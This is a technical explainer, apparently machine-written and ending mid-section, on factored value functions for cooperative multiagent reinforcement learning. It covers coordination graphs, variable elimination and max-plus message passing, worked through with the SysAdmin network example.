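# Factored value functions: coordination graphs, local Q-functions and coordinated reinforcement learning

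## The problem: a team's choices grow exponentially

A factored value function estimates future reward as a sum of terms, each of which depends on only a few parts of the situation. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning use such sums to control teams of agents, such as rescue robots or networked computers, that share one goal and have to choose their actions together. The number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five possible actions each have 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations at every moment, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this figure to explain why learning a separate value for every combination is rarely practical.

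*Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) proposed approximating a team's value function by a sum of local functions and using the structure of that sum to choose the team's actions. This method needed a model of how the team's environment behaves. *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) removed that requirement by letting the agents learn the local functions from experience.

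### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(x,a)$ that assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $x$, and a transition model $P(x' \mid x,a)$ that gives the probability that state $x'$ comes next. Time moves in discrete steps. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

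*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the model with a system administrator who maintains a ring of computers. Each machine either works or has failed. At each step, she can reboot one machine or do nothing, and she earns money for each working machine. In one version, where failures spread in only one direction around the ring, a working machine has a 0.95 chance of still working a step later if the machine before it works, and a 0.475 chance if that machine has failed. Failed machines rarely recover without a reboot, which always succeeds.

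A policy is a rule that names an action for every state: for each pattern of working and failed machines, which one to reboot. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well they do over the long run, and the usual measure discounts the future. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward fourteen steps away counts for a little under half, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 20. The value function $V^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted total from a given starting state:

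$$V^\pi(x) = E\left[R(x_0,a_0) + \gamma R(x_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(x_2,a_2) + \dots \mid x_0 = x\right]$$

where the policy picks every action. The Q-function leaves the first action open. It is the expected discounted future reward of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(x,a) = R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, V^\pi(x')$$

$Q$ is more convenient than $V$ for choosing actions because it rates each action in a state, while $V$ rates only the state. An administrator who has the Q-function of the best possible policy can act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q-value in the present state, $\arg\max_a Q(x,a)$, because the Q-values already include the long-term consequences. This is called the greedy choice. In practice she usually has only an estimate of that Q-function, and the quality of the policy she gets by applying the same rule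 depends on the estimate.

The number of states already grows exponentially for the lone administrator. Her $m$ machines have $2^m$ patterns of working and failed, so each added machine doubles the size of a table of $V$. Her choices remain manageable because there are only $m+1$ of them.

### A team as one decision-maker

Now each machine has its own administrator. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) describes such problems as multiagent MDPs, cooperative games in which all the players have the same utility function. The simplest approach is to treat the team as a single agent. Its action is a joint action, made up of one action for every agent at the same time step, and its reward is the total reward of all the agents. The definitions of $V$, $Q$ and the greedy choice then carry over unchanged.

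A team can be treated as a single agent only if its members share one objective and can together observe the whole state. Guestrin (2003), in *Planning Under Uncertainty in Complex Structured Environments*, gives the example of factory managers who maximize a common profit, but acknowledges that real managers also care about their own salaries, which makes the real factory partly competitive. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) describes the case where every agent observes everything, in which the cooperative problem becomes a standard single-agent MDP with a high-dimensional action.

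Guestrin, Koller and Parr tested their method on a team version of the computer network, which they called the multiagent SysAdmin problem. Each of $n$ machines has a status, which is good, faulty or dead, and a load, which is idle, loaded or process successful. Guestrin and colleagues spell out the rules in their learning paper:

- A job arrives at an idle machine with probability 0.5 per step.
- A loaded machine in good status finishes its job with probability 0.5 per step, and a faulty one with probability 0.25. Each finished job earns the team a reward of 1.
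- A dead machine runs nothing and stays dead until its agent reboots it.
- A reboot makes the status good, whatever it was before, and destroys any job in progress.
- Machines decay at random from good to faulty and then to dead, and a dead machine makes its neighbors more likely to go the same way.

At each step, each agent decides only whether to reboot its own machine. Suppose an agent's machine is faulty and halfway through a job. Waiting gives a one-in-four chance of a reward at this step, and rebooting loses the job. If the agent counted only its own jobs, it might well wait. But if its machine dies in the meantime, the neighbors' jobs are at greater risk, because a dead machine increases a neighbor's probability of dying by about 50%, according to Guestrin and colleagues. Since the reward is shared, the agent has to count those losses too. The shared reward also makes the agents' decisions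 interdependent, because the benefit of having machine 3 in good order at the next step depends partly on whether machine 4 is then good or dead, which agent 4 is deciding at the same moment.

Three status levels and three load levels give nine conditions per machine, so the network has $9^n$ states. Two options per agent give $2^n$ joint actions. A table with one Q-value for every state and joint action therefore has $18^n$ entries. For ten machines, that is about 3.5 billion states times 1,024 joint actions, or 3.6 trillion entries. A program that filled in a million entries per second would need about 41 days for this table and two years for the eleven-machine table. Faster hardware helps very little because each added machine multiplies the number of entries by 18.

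Even with a correct table, the team would still have to search it at every time step. Acting greedily means finding the joint action with the largest entry for the current state, and a network of thirty machines has over a billion joint actions.

Larger computers have not solved this problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) still lists the growth of the joint action space as a major challenge for multiagent reinforcement learning. It adds that this growth worsens other difficulties, such as working out which agent's action earned a shared reward (credit assignment).

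One way to avoid joint actions is for each agent to learn a Q-function over only its own actions and treat its teammates as part of the environment. The tables are then tiny, but the teammates are learning too, so the environment each agent is trying to predict keeps changing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this approach "useful but dangerous" and reports that it has done well in some cooperative tasks, especially with additions that stabilize it. But an agent whose Q-function covers only its own actions cannot represent that rebooting is a good idea only if its neighbor doesn't reboot.

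### A sum of local functions

Between one enormous table and $n$ isolated ones lies the idea of Guestrin, Koller and Parr, which fits in one line:

$$Q(x,a) \approx \sum_j Q_j(x_j, a_j)$$

The left side uses the full state and the full joint action. On the right, each $Q_j$ is a local Q-function that depends only on a few state variables, $x_j$, and a few agents' actions, $a_j$. Despite its single index, $a_j$ may contain the actions of two or three agents. A function's scope is the set of variables and actions it depends on. If the scope consists of the status of machine 3 and the action of agent 4, the function's value is the same whatever happens in the rest of the network.

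Guestrin and colleagues give the example of a section manager in a warehouse. Her local function may depend on the stock in her section, on what she decides to order, and on the prices and special offers that the sales manager sets. The customer support team is outside the function's scope. Its decisions may still affect what she should do by influencing the sales manager's decisions, but the sales manager's local function accounts for that influence, so hers doesn't need to. She has to observe only the state variables in her function's scope, which matters in a large organization where nobody can observe everything.

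For SysAdmin on a ring, a natural choice is to use one local function for each pair of neighboring machines. Each machine has nine possible conditions and its agent has two actions, which makes 18 combinations, so a table over a pair has 18 × 18 = 324 entries. Ten machines in a ring form ten neighboring pairs, so the ten tables have 3,240 entries in total.

| Machines in the ring | States | Joint actions | Entries in the full Q-table | Entries in the pair tables |
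|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59,049 | 32 | 1.9 million | 1,620 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 1,024 | 3.6 trillion | 3,240 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10^19 | about 1 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6,480 |
| 30 | 4.2 × 10^28 | about 1.1 billion | 4.6 × 10^37 | 9,720 |

Each additional machine multiplies the size of the full table by 18 and adds 324 entries to the pair tables. Local functions can also have scopes other than pairs. Guestrin derives his from how trouble spreads around a ring. Each depends on the statuses of three consecutive machines, the load of the middle one, and the actions of two agents. The statuses and the load have three levels each and the actions are yes-or-no, so each function also has 3⁴ × 2² = 324 entries.

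The saving requires that the effect of an agent's action depend only on its own machine and the neighboring ones. Suppose we want to estimate how much the team gains if agent 3 reboots its machine. In the sum of pair functions, only the terms for machines 2 and 3 and for machines 3 and 4 contain agent 3's action. The other terms are the same whether it reboots or not, so they cancel when we subtract the value of not rebooting from the value of rebooting. The estimated gain can therefore depend only on the conditions and actions of machines 2, 3 and 4. If the true gain also depends on what agent 7 does, no setting of the 3,240 numbers can represent it.

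### Factoring the state and factoring the team

The word "factored" covers two different economies here, and it is possible to have one of them without the other.

Factoring over state variables makes the value function compact. The planner stores a weighted sum of functions that each depend on a few variables, such as one function for each machine's status, instead of one number per state. This already helps when there is a single decision-maker. The lone administrator has too many states to list but only $m+1$ actions, so with a compact $V$ she can compute the Q-value of each action in turn.

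A team has too many joint actions to check one by one. Guestrin and colleagues say that their own earlier algorithms avoided the exponential growth in states but still enumerated every action, so they could not be used for teams. Factoring $Q$ over agents addresses the growth in actions. If each term of $Q$ depends on only a few agents' actions, the team can use the terms to find the best joint action without listing all of them. Variable elimination does this exactly, by maximizing over one agent's action at a time.

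Some problems allow us to factor the state or the joint action, but not both. A team that faces the same situation at every step has no state to factor, yet thirty agents with two options each still have about a billion joint actions. Now suppose that every reboot in a network caused a surge on a shared power line and so affected all the machines. A compact $V$ with one term per machine might still be a fair description of which situations are good, but the Q-function derived from it would have terms that contain every agent's action, so choosing a joint action would be as hard as before. SysAdmin allows both kinds of factoring because a reboot directly affects only one machine, and trouble spreads directly only to neighbors.

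An MDP whose state is a list of variables, each of which depends directly on only a few others one step earlier, is called a factored MDP. Its transition model takes little space to write down, but its exact value function generally does not. A dead machine endangers its neighbor at the next step, the neighbor's neighbor at the step after that, and eventually the far side of the ring, and the value function adds up rewards over all those steps. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues point out that the usual exact algorithms for MDPs work with a value for every state even when the model is compact. Approximating the value function with a sum of local functions relies on the hope that distant effects are weak enough, or arrive late enough to be heavily discounted, for the sum to come close.

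The usefulness of the idea then depends on three questions. The first is how a team finds the joint action that maximizes the sum. Once the agents know the current state, each pair table shrinks to four numbers, one for each combination of two yes-or-no decisions, so a ring of thirty machines has only 120 numbers to consider. But the pairs overlap, so the best choice for agent 3 depends on agent 4's choice, which depends on agent 5's, and so on around the ring. The second question is where the numbers in the local tables come from, given that nobody can compute the full Q-function first and then split it up. The third is how much the team loses by acting on the sum instead of the true Q-function. Guestrin cites a 2002 result by Allender and colleagues that compact approximate solutions with theoretical guarantees do not, in general, exist for factored MDPs, so there is no general assurance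 that this loss will be small.

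## Choosing the best joint action from local Q-functions

Once the team has its local Q-functions, it needs to find the joint action that maximizes their sum. Each pair of neighbors can't just take the best entry in its own table, because pairs that share an agent may choose different actions for it. Guestrin, Koller and Parr solved the problem exactly with variable elimination, which requires little computation as long as few agents depend directly on each other.

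### The coordination graph

Once the agents fill in the current state, each local Q-function depends on actions alone. Guestrin and colleagues explain the rest with four agents, whose local functions add up to

$$Q = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)$$

The coordination graph of this sum has a node for each agent and an edge between two agents whenever their actions appear in the same local function. Here the edges form a square connecting agents 1, 2, 4 and 3 in that order. Agents 1 and 4 have no edge between them, and neither do agents 2 and 3, but the agents in each pair can still influence each other through the other two.

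As an example, suppose each agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and the local Q-functions have the following values in the current state. Each column gives the two agents' actions in the order the function lists them.

| Local function | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁(a₁,a₂) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Q₂(a₂,a₄) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Q₃(a₁,a₃) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Q₄(a₃,a₄) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

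In another state the tables would hold other numbers, so the team has to solve a problem like this at every time step.

### Variable elimination, forward and backward

Variable elimination rests on a small fact of arithmetic: the larger of $x+y$ and $x+z$ is $x$ plus the larger of $y$ and $z$. Whatever doesn't depend on a choice can stay outside the maximization over that choice. Agent 4's action appears only in $Q_2$ and $Q_4$, so

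$$\max_{a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4} Q = \max_{a_1,a_2,a_3}\Big[Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + \max_{a_4}\big[Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)\big]\Big]$$

Agent 4 can't choose an action yet, because its best action depends on what agents 2 and 3 do. But it can find its best action for each of their four combinations of actions and record the resulting value of $Q_2 + Q_4$. These values define a new function, $f_4(a_2,a_3)$.

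| a₂, a₃ | If a₄ = 0 | If a₄ = 1 | f₄ | Agent 4's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 | 0 |

With agent 4 eliminated, the remaining three agents have to maximize $Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + f_4(a_2,a_3)$. Agent 3 appears in the last two terms, and it finds the action that maximizes their sum for each combination of actions by agents 1 and 2, as agent 4 did with its own terms.

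| a₁, a₂ | If a₃ = 0 | If a₃ = 1 | f₃ | Agent 3's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 6 | 0 |

That leaves $Q_1(a_1,a_2) + f_3(a_1,a_2)$, which agent 2 maximizes for each action of agent 1. If agent 1 takes action 0, the sum is 2 + 8 = 10 for $a_2 = 0$ and 0 + 5 = 5 for $a_2 = 1$, so agent 2 chooses action 0. If agent 1 takes action 1, the sum is 0 + 6 = 6 for $a_2 = 0$ and 3 + 6 = 9 for $a_2 = 1$, so agent 2 chooses action 1. Therefore $f_2(0) = 10$ and $f_2(1) = 9$, and agent 1 chooses action 0.

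The best total is therefore 10, and a backward pass recovers the actions that achieve it. Agent 1 has chosen 0, so agent 2's reply is 0. Agent 3 looks up its reply to $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 0$, which is 1. Agent 4 looks up its reply to $a_2 = 0$ and $a_3 = 1$, which is also 1. The joint action is (0,0,1,1), and adding its values from the original tables gives 2 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 10, which matches the total.

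The better joint action is easy to miss. The largest entry in $Q_1$ is 3, when agents 1 and 2 both take action 1. With those actions fixed, the other two agents can raise the total to at most 9, by both taking action 0. If any one agent then changes its action, the total falls to 4 or 5. The better joint action reverses all four agents' choices, so they have to switch together to reach it.

With so few agents, elimination saves little computation. Adding up the tables for all sixteen joint actions and comparing the totals takes 48 additions and 15 comparisons, while elimination takes 20 additions and 11 comparisons.

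Elimination was an old method by 2001. Umberto Bertelè and Francesco Brioschi described it in their 1972 book *Nonserial Dynamic Programming*. Ordinary dynamic programming handles a sequence of decisions, each tied only to its neighbors, while the nonserial kind handles decisions tied together in any pattern. In 1999 Rina Dechter presented the same scheme, under the name bucket elimination, as a common framework for many kinds of automated reasoning. It also works in Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilistic dependencies. Guestrin and colleagues call their algorithm virtually identical to the Bayesian-network version, and essentially a special case of a known method for influence diagrams, which add decisions to such networks. As far as they knew, they were the first to use elimination to coordinate a team. They also used the elimination steps to shrink the linear program that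 computes the value function. A later variant of elimination lets learning agents sample joint actions at random.

### Induced width

With more agents, elimination removes them one at a time. To remove an agent, it adds up all the remaining functions that contain that agent's action and maximizes the sum over that action. The result is a new function of the other agents' actions in the sum, and it replaces the functions that were added. If the sum involves $k$ other agents, the new function is a table with $2^k$ entries when each has two actions, or $5^k$ when each has five.

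The induced width is the largest $k$ that occurs during elimination. In the square it is 2, because agents 4 and 3 each depended on two others when they were eliminated, and agent 2 depended only on agent 1. Elimination time grows exponentially with the induced width but only linearly with the number of agents. *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* (2012) points out that the same is true of memory, because the agents have to store the tables they create.

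In the ring of thirty machines, each neighboring pair has a four-entry table. Agent 30's best action depends on the actions of agents 29 and 1, so eliminating it creates a new table for those two and leaves a ring of 29 agents. Later eliminations shrink the ring in the same way, so no agent ever has more than two neighbors. The first 28 eliminations create a four-entry table each, the next creates a two-entry table, and the last produces a single number, for a total of 115 new entries. That is slightly fewer than the 120 entries in the original tables and far fewer than the team's roughly one billion joint actions. Doubling the ring to sixty agents raises the number of new entries to 235 but squares the number of joint actions.

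A chain is even easier, because an agent at the end has only one neighbor. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a chain of twenty agents with five actions each. There are about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ joint actions, but the chain has only 19 links, each with a table of 25 entries, so 475 operations are enough to find the best joint action.

The order of elimination never changes the answer, but it can greatly change the amount of computation. Suppose one server is connected to 29 clients, with no edges between clients, and each agent has two actions. If we eliminate the clients first, each leaves a table of two entries, one for each action of the server. If we eliminate the server first, its table needs an entry for every combination of the clients' actions, which is more than 500 million entries. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so no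 known efficient method always succeeds. In practice, a simple rule does well. Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, always eliminate the agent that currently has the fewest neighbors, a heuristic they credit to Bertelè and Brioschi. In the server example, this rule starts with the clients.

No elimination order helps if every agent shares a function with every other agent. The first agent eliminated then depends on all the rest, and its table is nearly as large as the list of joint actions. The difficulty comes from the problem itself, so a cleverer algorithm would not avoid it. For example, the puzzle of coloring a map with three colors so that no two neighboring countries match can be turned into a joint-action problem by treating each country as an agent and each color as an action, and giving the team a reward of 1 for every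 border between different colors. The best joint action is rewarded for every border exactly when a proper coloring exists, so a fast method that always found the best joint action would also solve coloring puzzles quickly, and no such method is known. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, use a similar encoding to prove that on fully connected graphs even guaranteeing a constant fraction of the best reward is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Graphs without cycles are always easy. As *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) notes, the computation needed for exact maximization is exponential in the treewidth, which is the smallest induced width of any elimination order.

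### Who has to talk to whom

A central computer can run this procedure, or the agents can run it themselves by exchanging messages. *Joint Power Allocation in Interference-Limited Networks via Distributed Coordinated Learning* (2018) describes the exchange for the same four-agent graph. Each agent starts with its own local function. Agent 2 sends $Q_2$ to agent 4, which adds $Q_4$, computes $f_4$ and stores its list of replies without sending it. Agent 4 then sends $f_4$ to agent 3, agent 3 sends $f_3$ to agent 2, and agent 2, which also needs $Q_1$ from agent 1, sends $f_2$ back to agent 1. In the backward pass, agents send their choices to the agents that need them to look up a reply.

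Agents 2 and 3 exchange messages, although agents 1 and 4 never do. Agents 2 and 3 had no local function in common at first, but eliminating agent 4 created one, $f_4(a_2,a_3)$. Eliminating an agent connects all its neighbors, so the graph among the remaining agents can become denser. In larger graphs, elimination can therefore require a lot of computation even if every agent starts with only a few neighbors. According to Guestrin and colleagues, the induced width also limits how much any one agent has to communicate.

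The agents may not need to communicate if each one knows all the local functions and the whole relevant state, because each can then run its own copy of the algorithm and carry out its own part of the resulting joint action. The copies must break ties in the same way, because if two agents choose different but equally good joint actions, the combination they carry out may be bad. When agents communicate, ties are harmless because each agent announces its choice before the next one chooses.

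### Value rules: a graph that changes with the state

So far the graph has been the same in every state, and an edge adds the same amount of computation even when its agents don't need to coordinate. Two robots need to coordinate if they are about to meet in a narrow hallway, but not if they are in different buildings. Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller (2002), in *Context-Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs*, let the graph change with the state by writing the local functions as value rules. A value rule consists of a context, which specifies the values of some state variables and actions, and a number that the rule adds to the team's value whenever the context holds. In the hallway example, a single rule subtracts 1,000 if the two robots face each other there and both move straight ahead. With five actions per robot and one yes-or-no variable for whether they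 are face to face, a table for the same function would have 50 entries, 49 of them 0.

Several rules can apply at once, and their numbers add up, so a set of $k$ rules can produce up to $2^k$ different totals.

Once the agents observe the state, each discards the rules whose context doesn't match it. If the robots aren't facing each other, they discard the hallway rule, which also removes the edge between them unless another rule requires it. Elimination then runs on the remaining rules. The graph therefore changes from one time step to the next, even though the team computed its value function only once.

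An edge can also disappear because of the numbers in the rules. Suppose agent 1 has two rules. One adds 5 if agents 1 and 2 both act. The other adds 1 if agent 1 doesn't act, agent 2 acts and agent 3 makes a particular choice. Acting is always at least as good for agent 1 as not acting, so eliminating agent 1 leaves only the rule "add 5 if agent 2 acts", which doesn't involve agent 3. Something similar happened in the four-agent example. Agent 4's reply was 1 when agent 2 chose 0 and 0 when agent 2 chose 1, regardless of agent 3's choice, although the value of that reply did depend on agent 3.

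Rules also make the function easy to edit. If the designers learn that a room's floor can't bear two robots, they can add a rule with a large penalty for both entering. They can also delete a rule that has a small value but involves many agents, giving up a little accuracy for a simpler graph.

Splitting and merging rules takes more bookkeeping than looking up a table, and this can outweigh the saving. In a symposium version of the paper, Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller compared the planning time of rules and tables, including the linear program, on a variant of SysAdmin in which each machine receives packets from one randomly chosen neighbor at a time. On rings, rules were about twice as slow as tables. On a "reverse star", where every machine can send packets to machine 1, the running time grew exponentially with tables but only quadratically with rules. A table for machine 1 has to cover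 every combination of all the other machines, while the number of rules grows linearly because only one sender matters at any moment. Rules are therefore worth using when an agent could interact with many others but interacts with only a few at any one time.

### Max-plus: approximate maximization by passing messages

Jelle Kok and Nikos Vlassis used value rules and elimination to coordinate a robot soccer team at the University of Amsterdam. In *UvA Trilearn 2005 team*, a short team description, they report that elimination didn't scale well when many agents depended on each other, so they began experimenting with max-plus, an approximate method. Elimination also doesn't produce a joint action until both passes are complete, and a player near the ball may not have time to wait. In *Anytime algorithms for multiagent decision making using coordination graphs*, Vlassis, Elhorst and Kok argue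 that real-time teams need anytime algorithms, whose answers improve the longer they run. One candidate is coordinate ascent, in which agents take turns switching to their best action given what the others are doing. In the four-agent example, coordinate ascent would never leave the joint action worth 9 if it reached it.

In max-plus, every agent repeatedly sends a message to each of its neighbors. Write $q_i(a_i)$ for a payoff that depends on agent $i$ alone and $q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$ for the payoff function that $i$ shares with its neighbor $j$. The message from $i$ to $j$ is then

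$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = \max_{a_i}\Big[q_i(a_i) + q_{ij}(a_i,a_j) + \sum_{k \in \Gamma(i)\setminus j} \mu_{ki}(a_i)\Big] + c_{ij}$$

where $\Gamma(i)\setminus j$ stands for all of $i$'s neighbors except $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is a constant that we can take as zero for now. The message is a short list with one number for each action of the receiver. Each number estimates how much payoff the sender's side of the graph can contribute if the receiver takes that action. The sum leaves out what $j$ itself sent, so that $j$ doesn't get its own information straight back. To choose an action, each agent adds the messages it has received to its own payoff $q_i$ and takes the action with the largest total.

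This takes little computation because each incoming message depends only on $a_i$. Agent $i$ adds up the messages and maximizes over its own action, without considering combinations of its neighbors' actions. Messages also travel only along the original edges, so the graph never gets denser. The formula covers payoffs that depend on one or two agents. A function of three or more agents requires an extra artificial agent whose actions are the combinations of theirs, which can take a lot of computation if the group is large.

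Max-plus is exact on a tree (a graph without cycles). An agent at the tip of a branch has only one neighbor, so its first message is already correct. Its neighbor's message toward the rest of the tree becomes correct next, and so on until the messages stop changing. Each agent's total for an action is then the best payoff the whole team can get if the agent takes that action. If the agents send their messages in the right order, max-plus performs the same computation as the two passes of elimination. If actions tie, the agents can settle on one joint action by announcing their choices in a fixed order.

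On a graph with cycles, a message eventually travels back to the agent that sent it and is counted again. The four-agent square has a cycle, and max-plus still finds the best joint action there, (0,0,1,1), but the messages overstate its advantage. Agent 1's true advantage from taking action 0 is 1, the difference between 10 and 9. Once the messages have settled, those from agents 2 and 3 each favor action 0 by 2, so agent 1 computes an advantage of 4. The raw message values also grow by 10, the team's entire payoff, each time the messages go around the square. Kok and Vlassis control this growth by normalizing the messages, setting $c_{ij}$ so that each message averages zero. This doesn't affect the choices because only differences between actions matter.

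Normalizing doesn't guarantee that the messages settle. Suppose three agents form a triangle and each has two actions. Every pair earns 1 if they choose different actions, and agent 1 also slightly prefers action 0. Its first messages therefore slightly favor action 1 for agents 2 and 3. Agent 2's message to agent 3 then favors action 0, and agent 3's message to agent 1 favors action 1. The same happens in the other direction, so the two returning messages together outweigh agent 1's preference, and it switches to action 1. Each message agent 1 sends next combines its preference with only one of the returning messages, and the two cancel out. The messages that then return favor neither action, so agent 1 switches back to action 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

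Kok and Vlassis address this with an anytime version that occasionally computes the true total payoff of the current joint action and stores that action only if it is better than the one already stored. A central computer can do this easily. Without one, the agents need an agreed tree that connects all of them. An agent starts an evaluation when it estimates that one is worthwhile. The agents then hold their actions fixed and add up their payoffs along the tree to its root, which sends the total back to every agent.

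### How fast, and how close to the best

Kok and Vlassis compared max-plus with elimination on random graphs of fifteen agents. They generated 100 graphs for each number of edges from 8 to 37, so the average number of neighbors per agent ranged from about one to almost five. They tested all 3,000 graphs with three sets of payoffs. The first had five actions per agent, or about 30 billion joint actions, with payoffs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The second added one extreme value to each payoff function. The third had ten actions per agent, or a million billion joint actions. Max-plus always ran for 100 iterations, whether or not it had converged.

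Elimination was faster on sparse graphs, up to an average of about 2.5 neighbors per agent. Beyond that, its running time grew exponentially, while max-plus's grew in proportion to the number of edges. With close to five neighbors and five actions per agent, elimination took 23.8 seconds on average and max-plus took 10.18 milliseconds, making max-plus more than 2,000 times as fast. Elimination slowed down because the average induced width rose from 1.23 on graphs with one to two neighbors per agent to 6.37 on graphs with four to five. An agent that depends on six others with five actions each has to compute its best action for 15,625 combinations of their actions.

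With ten actions per agent, elimination has to prepare for a million combinations of actions. On the densest graphs in the set, it took an average of 339.76 seconds, while max-plus took 31.61 milliseconds. These averages understate the gap, because Kok and Vlassis excluded the graphs on which elimination ran out of memory, which were 466 of the 700 with more than four neighbors per agent.

Kok and Vlassis scored each joint action on a scale from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. On graphs with fewer than two neighbors per agent, plain max-plus came close to the best payoff within a few iterations. Its average score fell as the graphs became denser and the number of actions rose, and single runs alternated between good and bad joint actions. The extreme payoffs helped because they made some combinations clearly preferable. The anytime version did better on all the graphs and found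 near-optimal joint actions in all three sets, although the denser graphs needed more iterations. Kok and Vlassis plot the scores on axes from 0.8 to 1 and give no exact averages. The difference between the two versions suggests that max-plus often finds a good joint action and then moves to a worse one.

Max-plus, also called max-sum, did less well when Yang and colleagues tested it on graphs that connect every agent with every other agent. These graphs are much denser than Kok and Vlassis's, with 17 neighbors per agent when there are 18 agents. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 random seeds, three actions per agent and between 2 and 18 agents, and found the true optimum by checking every joint action. They allowed max-plus 100 iterations, ten times the usual limit in earlier work, but it found the best joint action less often as the number of agents rose, and its average loss of payoff grew.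 Such mistakes can also damage learning, because a learning team uses the same maximization to decide which actions to try and to estimate future rewards.

Researchers still use the method on dense graphs, usually with some way of calming the messages. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train teams of up to ten agents to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. A neural network supplies a payoff function for every pair of agents, and max-sum picks the joint action. They damp the messages, which means that each new message is a mixture of the freshly computed one, $\hat{\mu}$, and the previous one:

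$$\mu^{\text{new}} = (1-d)\,\hat{\mu} + d\,\mu^{\text{old}}, \qquad d = 0.3$$

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues stop after ten iterations. With ten agents and 25 actions each, that takes about 560,000 sums per decision, while the team has $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ joint actions. They report that the resulting joint actions are near-optimal for teams of this size, but convergence isn't guaranteed, because any graph that connects every pair of three or more agents contains cycles. Even when the messages converge, the answer can be wrong. In the triangle, the same damping stops the oscillation, but the messages settle at values that score agent 1's two actions equally, although action 0 is slightly better.

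## Computing the local functions from a known model

In the four-agent example, the tables of local Q-values were given. To compute such tables, Guestrin and colleagues used a model of the environment's transition probabilities and rewards. They approximated the value function as a weighted sum of small functions, found the weights by solving one optimization problem, and derived the local Q-functions from the result.

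### A compact model without a compact value function

Even writing the model down takes some care. A full transition table needs a probability for every combination of state, joint action and next state, which comes to about 2 × 10^66 entries for thirty SysAdmin machines. In 1995 Craig Boutilier and colleagues proposed describing large MDPs with dynamic Bayesian networks, which list, for each state variable, the few variables and actions that directly affect its next value. These are the variable's parents. The probability of a complete next state is then a product of small factors:

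$$P(x' \mid x,a) = \prod_i P\big(x'_i \mid \text{parents of } x'_i\big)$$

In a one-way ring, a machine's next status depends on its present status, the status of the machine before it and its own agent's action. Its next load depends on its present load, its status and the same action. The probabilities for each variable fit in a table with 18 rows of three entries, so thirty machines need only 3,240 numbers. The reward also splits into a separate term for each machine.

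The exact value function usually isn't compact, because failures spread from machine to machine. In their 2003 journal paper, Guestrin and colleagues work through an example with four machines in a ring and one administrator, using slightly different probabilities from those given earlier. Without a reboot, a working machine is still working one step later with probability 0.9 if the machine before it works and 0.5 if that machine has failed. A failed machine recovers with probability 0.09 and 0.05 respectively in the same two cases.

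Suppose machines 2 and 3 both work. Machine 3 then works at the next step with probability 0.9, whether or not machine 1 works now. Machine 1 matters two steps ahead because it affects whether machine 2 still works at the next step. The probability that machine 3 works after two steps is 0.78 if machine 1 works now and 0.64 if it has failed. Three steps ahead, machine 3's condition also depends on the machine before machine 1, and each further step adds one more machine until the scope covers the whole ring.

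The value function adds up the rewards from all these steps. In a ring of ten machines, a machine's expected reward nine steps from now depends on all ten, and with a discount factor of 0.95 that reward still counts for 63% of its undiscounted value. The best action may also depend on the condition of every machine, because an administrator who can reboot only one has to compare each failed machine with all the others.

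Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr suggested in 1999 that many value functions are close to a sum of functions that each depend on a few variables.

### Basis functions and their backprojections

Koller and Parr's approximation has the form

$$V(x) \approx \sum_j w_j\, h_j(x)$$

where each $h_j$ is a basis function, a fixed function of a few variables, and each $w_j$ is a weight to be computed. For the ring of four, Guestrin and colleagues use five basis functions. One is the constant 1, and each of the others equals 1 if a particular machine works and 0 if it has failed. The planner picks these functions by hand, and the choice limits how good the approximation can get. A sum of these five can't represent, for example, that a working machine is worth more when its neighbor also works.

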